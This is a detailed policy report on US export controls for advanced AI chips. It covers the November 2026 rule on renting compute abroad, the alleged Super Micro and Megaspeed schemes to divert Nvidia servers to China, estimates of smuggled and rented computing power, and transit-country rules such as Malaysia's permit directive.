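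The rule also makes what the law firm Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. According to the rule's introduction, a licence was already required to export advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Read broadly, that could include chips that a Malaysian company bought to rent to a Chinese one.

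Providers can reply that they bought the chips themselves, owned them throughout and relied on what BIS had said in 2009 and 2014. Their case probably depends on the details of each deal. If a data centre bought chips for general rental and found a Chinese tenant later, it is hard to argue that the seller exported them for the tenant. Officials would have a stronger argument if the Chinese company had chosen the servers, paid in advance and reserved all the capacity before the data centre ordered them. Some of the largest deployments may have been closer to the second case, because few data centre companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips without a committed customer.

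### Early effects

Chinese companies expected restrictions and tried to act before they came. According to Bot Mutiny, Reuters cited three unnamed people in reporting on 12 November that some had contacted data centre operators about reserving capacity and that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing the same. A company that secured capacity in time gained little if it was over the threshold, because its provider still needs a licence by February.

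Once the rule was in force, Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, Stan (2026) quotes the chief executive of the market data firm Liquid Compute, who said the data centres were "trying to broker" their spare capacity "into the US". On the firm's index, the price of renting a B300 fell by 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Part of that fall may have come before the announcement on 16 November, and a few weeks of prices are weak evidence. But the search for new customers suggests that providers did not expect BIS to license all the old ones.

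Renting 223 B300s costs about $14 million a year at the new price. A Chinese developer can still spend almost that much at each unrelated data centre without any provider needing a licence.

Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that the company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Moonshot may keep some of that power, because BIS may license some of its providers and the company can still rent smaller amounts without a licence.

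Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, planned to release a model of about 3 trillion parameters in November but missed the date. One of Reuters' sources said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already late before the rule could have had much effect. It was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a model a quarter the size and said a new design let it match much larger ones.

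## How chips are diverted through resellers and third countries

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad never takes delivery of them. If it wants the chips themselves and cannot get a licence, someone has to buy them under another name and move them to China. Much of the public evidence of how this works comes from a case that federal prosecutors in New York brought in March 2026. They allege that people linked to the server builder Super Micro got a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as cover for buyers in China. One defendant has pleaded guilty, but no court has yet tested the allegations against the others.

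### The alleged route to China

According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the server builder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker and "fixer". The indictment does not name the builder, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. The Southeast Asian customer appears only as "Company-1".

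Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and had executives at Company-1 order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 used a logistics company to repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

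*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* recounts from the indictment that the servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips. BIS then applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for sending such chips to China, and neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to do so. Because Company-1 appeared to be the end user, the departments that review licences received no application for China. Super Micro's own compliance team decided whether to ship, and prosecutors say the defendants prepared false records to get the orders approved.

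The stop in Taiwan also limited what BIS could see. Only the first leg would normally appear in the US export filing system, and it could look like a routine transfer to Super Micro's own premises.

Orders from the front company, Company-1, grew quickly. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Company-1 was Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal year 2024, bringing in $99.7 million in revenue. That fiscal year ended in June 2024, so about $2.4 billion of the alleged $2.5 billion came later. Across 2024 and 2025, Company-1 accounted for 5% of Super Micro's revenue, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

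Some of this growth was a rush to ship servers before the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which was due to start in mid-May 2025. After the government announced the rule in January, Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers, about a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May. The four months' notice gave the alleged smugglers a deadline to beat, but BIS shelved the rule in May and the licence requirement never took effect.

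### What each check showed

Super Micro and BIS checked Company-1 several times. The table sets what they saw against what prosecutors allege.

| Check | What the checker saw | What prosecutors say was true |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's approval of the orders | Orders, records and messages naming Company-1 as the end user | The end customers were in China |
| Super Micro's questions about storage | Leases for enough data centre space | The leases were false |
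| Super Micro's audit, late 2024 | An inspection by one of its own auditors | Chang had arranged for a "friendly" auditor |
| Super Micro's audit, August 2025 | 2,107 units in three warehouses | The defendants had put out replicas to stand in for servers already sent to China |
| BIS's inspection, December 2025 | Boxed servers with labels and serial numbers | Some of the same replicas were in the boxes |

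As Company-1's purchases grew, the compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits, but Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds removed. BIS's advice to pass suspicions up to a senior official depends on that official being honest, and in this case one of the people pressing for the shipments sat on the board.

The leases were meant to show whether Company-1 had room for everything it was buying. If the 2,107 units in the August audit had been eight-chip H100 servers, they would have needed about 21 megawatts before cooling. Forging a lease is far easier than securing that much power, so a visit to the leased site or a call to its electricity supplier might have exposed the deception.

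An outside review also found no evidence that anyone at Super Micro had tried to get round export controls. The company's accounting firm, Ernst & Young, resigned in October 2024, and a new board member then led an investigation with a law firm and forensic accountants. According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, the investigation examined 11 export transactions that Ernst & Young had raised and judged the compliance programme reasonable. The alleged scheme was already running by then. It is unclear whether any of the 11 transactions involved Company-1, and a sample chosen for other reasons could easily have missed the scheme.

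The August 2025 audit was supposed to be more rigorous. Sun allegedly expected to need about 100 people, forklift drivers and a shuttle bus to prepare for it. According to the indictment, Super Micro's compliance employee was elsewhere during the inspection, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly.

The 2,107 units counted in the audit were probably only part of what Company-1 bought over the two years. If the company had spent the whole $2.5 billion on them, each would have cost about $1.2 million, well above the usual price of an eight-chip server. Some purchases came after the audit, and Company-1 may have claimed to keep others elsewhere, but an auditor could have compared the count with Super Micro's own sales records. An auditor also could not tell from counting boxes whether the machines inside worked.

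It is less certain that the BIS inspection failed. According to an early report, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026), the replicas fooled the Commerce Department, but the US Department of Justice describes only "an attempt to pass" the inspection. The department also has surveillance camera images of Sun and another broker putting labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas before the inspection. Sun allegedly gave the BIS officer a false name and said that he worked for Company-1's law firm.

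Agents arrested Liaw and Sun three months later. In December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche said the investigation behind the newest charges had been going on for more than a year, so it began before the inspection or at about the same time. The BIS officer may have known more than Sun realised. Even so, the inspection came about seven months after the rush of shipments in spring 2025.

### Pleas and replies

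Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The plea makes it much harder to argue that no scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive.

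Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the company is a victim, and the company later blamed "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process. The prosecutors' account partly supports this, because it describes a compliance team that the defendants had to deceive. But BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, and Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president. If the allegations are true, Super Micro could still face a civil penalty even though Liaw deceived it.

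Super Micro's independent directors have begun another investigation, with outside lawyers and forensic consultants. It could influence whether the Justice Department brings charges. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer, told Gerut that the worst outcome for the company would be an investigation the department did not trust.

### The Megaspeed charges

On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors widened the case by charging Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, alongside Liaw and Chang (US Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment*, 2026). Shao, who is at large, allegedly financed the purchase of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and its customers, and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. The Justice Department says one of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems (AFP, *US indicts three on smuggling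 Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. The company did not immediately reply to Reuters about the indictment, but said in November that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with US export controls (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, 2026).

Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed as a customer from February 2025. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Sun then allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's compliance checks. Prosecutors say Liaw responded by asking Sun to place Shao's order, for over 1,000 Nvidia servers, through a Japanese company, and told him that Megaspeed was the real buyer. According to Farrell's *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar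 Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (2026), some of the servers were to contain Blackwell chips. At eight chips a server, the order would have come to more than 8,000 chips.

A name check on the Japanese company would have found nothing about Megaspeed. Japan is also a close US partner with its own export controls, so an order from there attracts less suspicion. Japan is not among the five countries that the November 2026 rule added for diversion risk, so if a smuggler tried the same substitution today, the seller would still have to check its customer to find the real buyer.

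The allegations about Megaspeed suggest that it can also be hard to tell who controls a company. The indictment refers to an "Owner-1", whom a person familiar with the case identified to Reuters as Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. She stepped down as managing director in November 2023, but prosecutors say that she "maintained a leadership role" and continued to work with Shao. They have not charged her, and Reuters could not reach her for comment. US officials have separately accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

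A seller that checked only the current list of directors would have missed an owner who had formally stepped back. It might also have missed Shao, who allegedly provided the money. Ownership checks trace shares and headquarters, so they could miss a Chinese businessman who pays for a Singaporean company's servers without holding its shares. A seller that asked where the money came from might find him.

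Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025, about four months after Super Micro's block. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), has said the company did so because Megaspeed would not open some boxes, according to a Fortune report cited in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). If that account is right, Nvidia banned Megaspeed for refusing to open boxes during an inspection after delivery, and did not require proof of where any chips had gone.

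US authorities say they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but a seller searching government lists would not have learned this. Super Micro, which builds servers, and Nvidia, which designs the chips, each had to reach their own conclusion about Megaspeed. Super Micro found it unacceptable months before Nvidia added it to its own list.

Jensen Huang told Congress in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and he promised to "get to the bottom" of it. The indictment followed within days. Nvidia has since said it is cooperating with the government, and it delayed its quarterly report while it examined possible export control violations. Jensen Huang also had a personal relationship with Alice Huang, a potential conflict of interest that makes it more important to know who at Nvidia decided to supply Megaspeed. Neither he nor Nvidia is charged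 with taking part in the scheme, and Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that he broke the law.

Huang testified that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". This fairly describes the long sales chain, but it is a weaker explanation in the case of Megaspeed, which Nvidia knew well enough to ban by name.

### Cases in Thailand, Taiwan and Iran

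US prosecutors charged three other people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English sought millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California hardware company. The sum is far smaller than the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case, but this alleged scheme also depended on a third country that sellers could supply more freely than China.

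The November 2026 rule covers Thailand, so a false Thai end user would now have to convince government reviewers as well as the seller, unless it could pass as a branch of an American company.

Taiwanese prosecutors have indicted nine people over Nvidia B300 chips, which are more powerful than any chips named in the first Super Micro indictment. Local prosecutions matter because evidence and suspects are in Taiwan, where the authorities can search a warehouse or question a freight company themselves. US prosecutors have charged Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, but cannot try him unless he comes into their custody.

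The same method has been used to divert other computer equipment. Super Micro pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. Gerut reports that the company had sent servers, motherboards and chassis through a distributor in Dubai six times between 2001 and 2003. BIS alleged that a senior sales director knew, or had reason to know, about the embargo, and that the company had declared to the US government that the goods needed no licence.

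Super Micro paid three US agencies a total of about $455,000. A sentencing memo called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes". The company had set up an export control programme before the government brought charges. None of its founders were charged in that case, and a company can change a lot in 20 years. But the alleged sales to Company-1 were worth more than 5,000 times the combined penalties, so penalties of that size would do little to deter a similar scheme.

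### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the buyer of record had a believable reason to want the goods and was in a country that could receive them more easily than the real destination could. Company-1 also built a trading history with Super Micro, which may have made its later orders more convincing, since a large customer that pays for its orders usually looks safer to a seller over time. The usual checks that a buyer exists and can pay would not have exposed the deception, which concerned what happened to the servers after the sale.

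Company-1's orders, end-use statements and leases were also consistent with each other, because the same group of people allegedly produced or arranged them. A reviewer learns little from comparing such documents, however many there are. Evidence from somebody with no part in the sale, such as a landlord or an electricity company, would have been more useful. The logistics company that repacked the servers was also in a position to know where they went, but none of the checks that prosecutors describe involved its records.

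Nobody outside the scheme appears to have confirmed where the servers were soon after delivery. Super Micro sent auditors, which is more than the general US rules require of a seller. But the main audit came about three months after the spring rush, which left enough time to move the servers and replace them with replicas. The rules also do not require most buyers to keep an inventory log or report where their chips are.

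The Super Micro cases also involve alleged wrongdoing within the seller's own sales management. BIS accused a sales director in the Iran case, and prosecutors now accuse Liaw, who was in charge of business development. Most rules on customer checks are written for an honest seller that a buyer might deceive. They work poorly if the person who gains from the sale can influence the person who checks it.

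### Attempts that screening stopped

After the March arrests, Nvidia called diversion "a losing proposition across the board", saying that it does not service diverted systems and that "the enforcement mechanisms are rigorous and effective". Some evidence supports this view. Super Micro's compliance team identified Megaspeed as an unacceptable customer, and Nvidia later did the same. The Thailand case may also support it, because prosecutors describe chips that the defendants sought, and a conspiracy charge does not require that any chips reached China.

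Court records also understate what the checks prevent, because a front company that fails a seller's screening and gives up does not usually appear in an indictment. Even a check that only delays a buyer can leave evidence. The block on Megaspeed allegedly forced Liaw to bring in another company and to explain the arrangement to Sun by text message, and prosecutors can now use those messages against him.

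But the Megaspeed block targeted one company by name, and the people behind the orders allegedly kept trying. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia's ban, Liaw is said to have asked Shao, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" The lack of service from Nvidia also does not seem to have deterred buyers enough to prevent $2.5 billion in sales.

The indictment also contains some direct evidence about deterrence. In March 2025 an executive at Company-1 sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests, and he replied with sobbing emojis. Super Micro's auditors counted the 2,107 units that month, and prosecutors say Liaw was placing new orders within days.

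## How much computing power gets through

Prosecutors allege that about $2.5 billion of servers passed through the front company in the Super Micro case. Researchers can't count undetected shipments, so they estimate the total from customs records, known smuggling cases and the market for banned chips inside China. They usually express it in "H100-equivalents", found by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5 and an H20 as 0.15. Like the TPP limits, this measure leaves out memory, so it understates how useful an H20 is for running finished models.

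### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

An international shipment should appear in two sets of customs statistics, as one country's export and another's import. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for the research group Epoch AI, compares the two for servers in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

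Smuggling could produce such a gap because the sender has more reason to lie than the receiver. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so a Chinese importer can declare the servers truthfully. Malaysian customs, however, has caught senders making false declarations. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that 72 AI servers were declared as "computer components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a second shipment, falsely labelled as electric components. Neither shipment would have appeared in Malaysia's figures as a server export.

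There are also innocent reasons for two countries' figures to disagree:

- Customs authorities usually record imports by country of origin but exports by the last destination they know of. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a Singaporean distributor, which sells them to China, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Singapore.
- One country may classify a product as a server and the other as computer parts.
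- Import values normally include freight and insurance, which export values leave out.
- A server that leaves in December may arrive in January and fall into a different year.

Freight and timing are far too small to explain a sixfold difference over two years. Sales through a third country and differences in classification could explain much more of it. Those explanations would be less convincing if the gap opened only after the chip controls tightened, or if it existed for servers but not for other Malaysian electronics. Juniewicz calls the pattern "consistent with" smuggling, which is a weaker claim than that smuggling caused it.

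Customs headings are also too broad to identify AI chips reliably. Tom's Hardware reported that when Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia surged, the public codes could not separate AI servers from cheap laptops. If the whole $3.2 billion were smuggled AI servers, that would be roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in known cases. But the comparison misses chips that took other routes and any shipment that both the sender and the receiver described falsely.

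### Early estimates from known cases

Before much smuggling had taken place, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried (CNAS 2023). CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

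CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each unknown quantity from a plausible range and calculates the total. The spread of these totals gives the estimate's range. The model covered two routes. In the first, shell companies bought small lots from resellers in various countries. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies, placed large orders directly with server builders or chip makers, and sent part of those orders on to China. CNAS took figures such as the number of these companies and the size of their orders from news reports where it could.

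As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called this data "patchy and likely unreliable". Brokers can advertise chips they do not have, and several brokers can advertise the same chips.

CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing power for AI training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. This range is too wide to tell whether smuggling was a minor problem or a major failure of export controls.

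### The estimate for smuggling to the end of 2025

The most recent full estimate, from Epoch AI in April 2026, is that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of this arrived in 2025, when B200s became available and the US briefly stopped sales of the H20. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips for sale in China.

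For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up public allegations of diversion, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, the step that affects the estimate most. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, and investigators and journalists find a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 520,000. It is about 160,000 if they find 80 per cent, and 1.3 million if they find 10 per cent.

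Epoch AI used a median detection rate of about 25 per cent, influenced by figures for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either. Epoch AI argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments. Using this rate, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of about 530,000.

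The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and that each sold roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five dealers would sell 150,000 chips a year at 2,000 each, but only 15,000 at 200 each. Epoch AI then added an allowance for users who arrange smuggling without a dealer. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

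The two results are close but not fully independent, because they share some cases and the dealer model borrows assumptions from CNAS. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reached a lower median of 452,000, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million, but it also started from the CNAS figure for 2024. The agreement between these estimates is therefore weaker support than three separate measurements would be. All three still put the flow well above what CNAS expected in 2023.

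### Why seizures and prosecutions are a poor measure

The two Malaysian seizures were worth about $25 million together, less than 1 per cent of the trade gap for 2024–25. This is not an interception rate, because the seizures happened in 2026. More seizures could mean that smuggling has grown or that customs officers are inspecting more cargo. Counts of documented shipments also miss some smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million and said that its count almost certainly understated the total.

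Prosecutions lag behind the smuggling and vary widely in size. The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations make up about nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Super Micro case. The increase reflected new public information rather than more smuggling.

Allegations can also overstate the flow. Epoch AI counted about 50,000 Megaspeed chips as possibly diverted because Nvidia had found only 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. If that is right, Epoch AI's list shrinks by about two-fifths. The simulation already included the possibility that none of these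 chips had gone to China.

A newer allegation, however, involves more chips than the roughly 157,000 on Epoch AI's whole list. Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS estimate, cites a report by The Information that the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang helped arrange the movement of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The report relies on two people who know her, prosecutors have not charged her, and an unknown share of the chips may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

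CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* concludes that people probably underestimate how common evasion is, because they underestimate how many tactics smugglers have and the effect of combining them.

### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents outside China (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). Renting most of this computing power was legal until November 2026, so the estimate mainly reflects how much the rules left uncovered, not how much people evaded them through smuggling.

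ChinaTalk reached its figure by adding up possible capacity at data centres known to serve Chinese companies and multiplying the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is a site in Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Rental leaves no unexplained gap in customs records, because the chips stay in Malaysia. The best evidence is in the cloud companies' customer accounts, but none of the four major American providers would tell ChinaTalk what share of its computing power serves companies headquartered in China.

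About 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 are available for commercial rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). If Chinese customers rented a tenth of those, they would have 900,000, close to ChinaTalk's median. Nobody outside the industry knows whether a tenth is realistic. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds solid evidence that Chinese companies rent chips in third countries. It finds much less information about them renting chips inside the United States, but thinks this is probably happening too.

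Chinese developers can probably use overseas chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The delay should matter little, because the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with each other, inside one site, and the developer in China only needs to send the training data once and collect the finished model. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips that they used remotely in Southeast Asia.

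### The leak compared with China's total supply

The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates for all of China's AI computing power, which add up to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Source of computing power | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
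| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of China's AI computing power. Grunewald similarly judged in November 2026 that they probably made up almost half. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total, but it leaves rented chips out of that comparison.

A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the computing power that China needs to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk is confident in that number only to within a factor of ten. A reader's comment cites a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If he meant 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. It equals only half as many if he meant 8-bit operations.

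Smuggling is also large compared with China's own production. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is nearly three-quarters of ChinaTalk's total for all AI chips that Chinese companies have made. Even that total includes some Huawei processors with dies that TSMC made in Taiwan. Chinese chips also may not perform as well as their makers advertise. CNAS found hardware information for 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, and developers had trained only two of them on Chinese chips.

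Epoch AI's 660,000 leaked H100-equivalents are only about 3 per cent of the global stock, about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. It projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The controls have therefore probably kept China's supply far below what its companies would otherwise have bought, although smuggling has added substantially to it.

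Licensed sales could soon change these proportions. Grunewald estimated in November that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences. If the roughly 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong crossed the border, they would add nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025.

### Whether smuggled chips are useful without support

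For years Nvidia's first reply was that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", as Tom's Hardware quoted it. Sun's guilty plea has made that position untenable. Nvidia also argues that smuggled chips are a poor basis for a large data centre without Nvidia's servicing.

Chips in big training runs break down often. Meta's 2024 technical report on its Llama 3 models lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, more than half of them caused by chip problems. At the same rate, a cluster of 2,400 H100s would have a chip problem about every day and a half. An operator can often restart the job or swap in a spare server, but eventually needs parts and people who can do repairs. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how easily engineers outside Nvidia can fix the hardware.

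Support has sometimes been available. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese electrical appliance company. According to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI, the order was so large that Nvidia staff had to visit to check that the equipment was properly installed. This is one case from 2024, and it does not show that Nvidia knew where the chips had come from or that it repaired them later.

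Buyers' behaviour is further evidence against Nvidia's argument. In one case on Epoch AI's list, servers originally priced at about $50 million sold for $103 million. Buyers who pay double, without a warranty, presumably expect the machines to work. Press reports also describe many orders of 200 or 300 chips, which are easier to keep running than one enormous cluster and are well suited to serving finished models. Because many orders are this small, the national total is a poor guide to how many smuggled chips any one developer can use together for training.

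Poor maintenance could still reduce the computing power China gets from these chips over time. ChinaTalk's total does not subtract chips that have stopped working, and smuggled chips are probably the hardest for their owners to repair or replace.

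## What intermediary countries screen themselves

Many of the chips that reach China illegally pass through a third country. A server might leave a factory in Taiwan, wait in a warehouse at Kuala Lumpur's airport and then fly on to its real buyer. Malaysian customs officers can search that warehouse, which BIS cannot do, but they enforce Malaysian law and may have no legal ground to act on a shipment that breaks only US rules.

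The transit country may also have little reason to want such a law. It would pay for the inspections and lose some business, while the security benefit would go mainly to the United States. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that data centre investment in Malaysia rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion (about $24 billion) in the first half of 2026, almost 44 per cent of all approved investment. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to disclose their end users.

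### What the international rules cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main international agreement on exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its 42 member states agree on a list of items to control, and each then writes the list into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Changes to the list need consensus, so Russia, a member, can block new controls on chips. China, Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil are not members, though some base their lists on the Wassenaar one.

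The Wassenaar list rates computers differently from entry 3A090. Its measure, "adjusted peak performance", counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, and the list controls computers that score above 70. Scientific simulations often need that precision, but AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. By Nvidia's published figures, a server with eight H100s can perform at least 272 trillion 64-bit operations a second. The formula multiplies this by 0.3 or 0.9, depending on the type of processor, so the server scores at least 82. A server with eight B300s can perform only about 10 trillion and scores 9 at most. The list therefore controls the older H100 server but not the B300 server, even though the B300 has more than three times the H100's TPP and its server is much better for AI.

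The European Union's dual-use regulation, adopted in 2021, applies the Wassenaar list in every member state. National authorities issue the licences and can also require them for unlisted goods that may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. In 2025 the EU added to its own list some advanced computing circuits and assemblies that are not on the Wassenaar list.

EU controls still cover less than American ones. They apply mainly when goods leave the EU, so a sale in Frankfurt to a Chinese company's German subsidiary is not an export under EU law, while BIS requires a licence for it. The EU also has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and it does not treat renting out computing power as an export.

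### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's list of strategic items resembles the EU's, so it had a similar gap for AI chips. On 14 July 2025, under pressure from the United States, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) closed part of it with a directive. Bernama's *MITI Imposes Permit Requirement On US-Origin AI Chip Exports, Transshipments* reported that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit from that day. Chips on the strategic items list already needed one, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*.

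The directive borrows the American measures. Its main chip category, 3U090, has thresholds for TPP and performance density, according to Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026). Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, a firm must fill in an assessment form if its product meets the specifications or if it cannot tell. It must send the form at least 30 days before shipment, giving the chip model, the next destination, the end user and the intended use. Where applicable, it must also attach the origin country's permission for the re-export. The ministry then decides whether the firm needs a permit. An honest firm that wanted to send B300s to China would therefore probably have to show Malaysia a US licence.

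The legal basis is narrower than the announcement suggests. The directive relies on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers unlisted goods when someone knows or suspects that they are connected with restricted activities. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) says the purpose is to restrict chips that may be used in activities relating to weapons of mass destruction. A shipment to a Chinese chatbot company does not fit that description well, so a defendant might argue that the permit rule did not apply. It may be easier to prove that a firm lied about its cargo, and MITI (2025) warns in the directive that it can act against false declarations.

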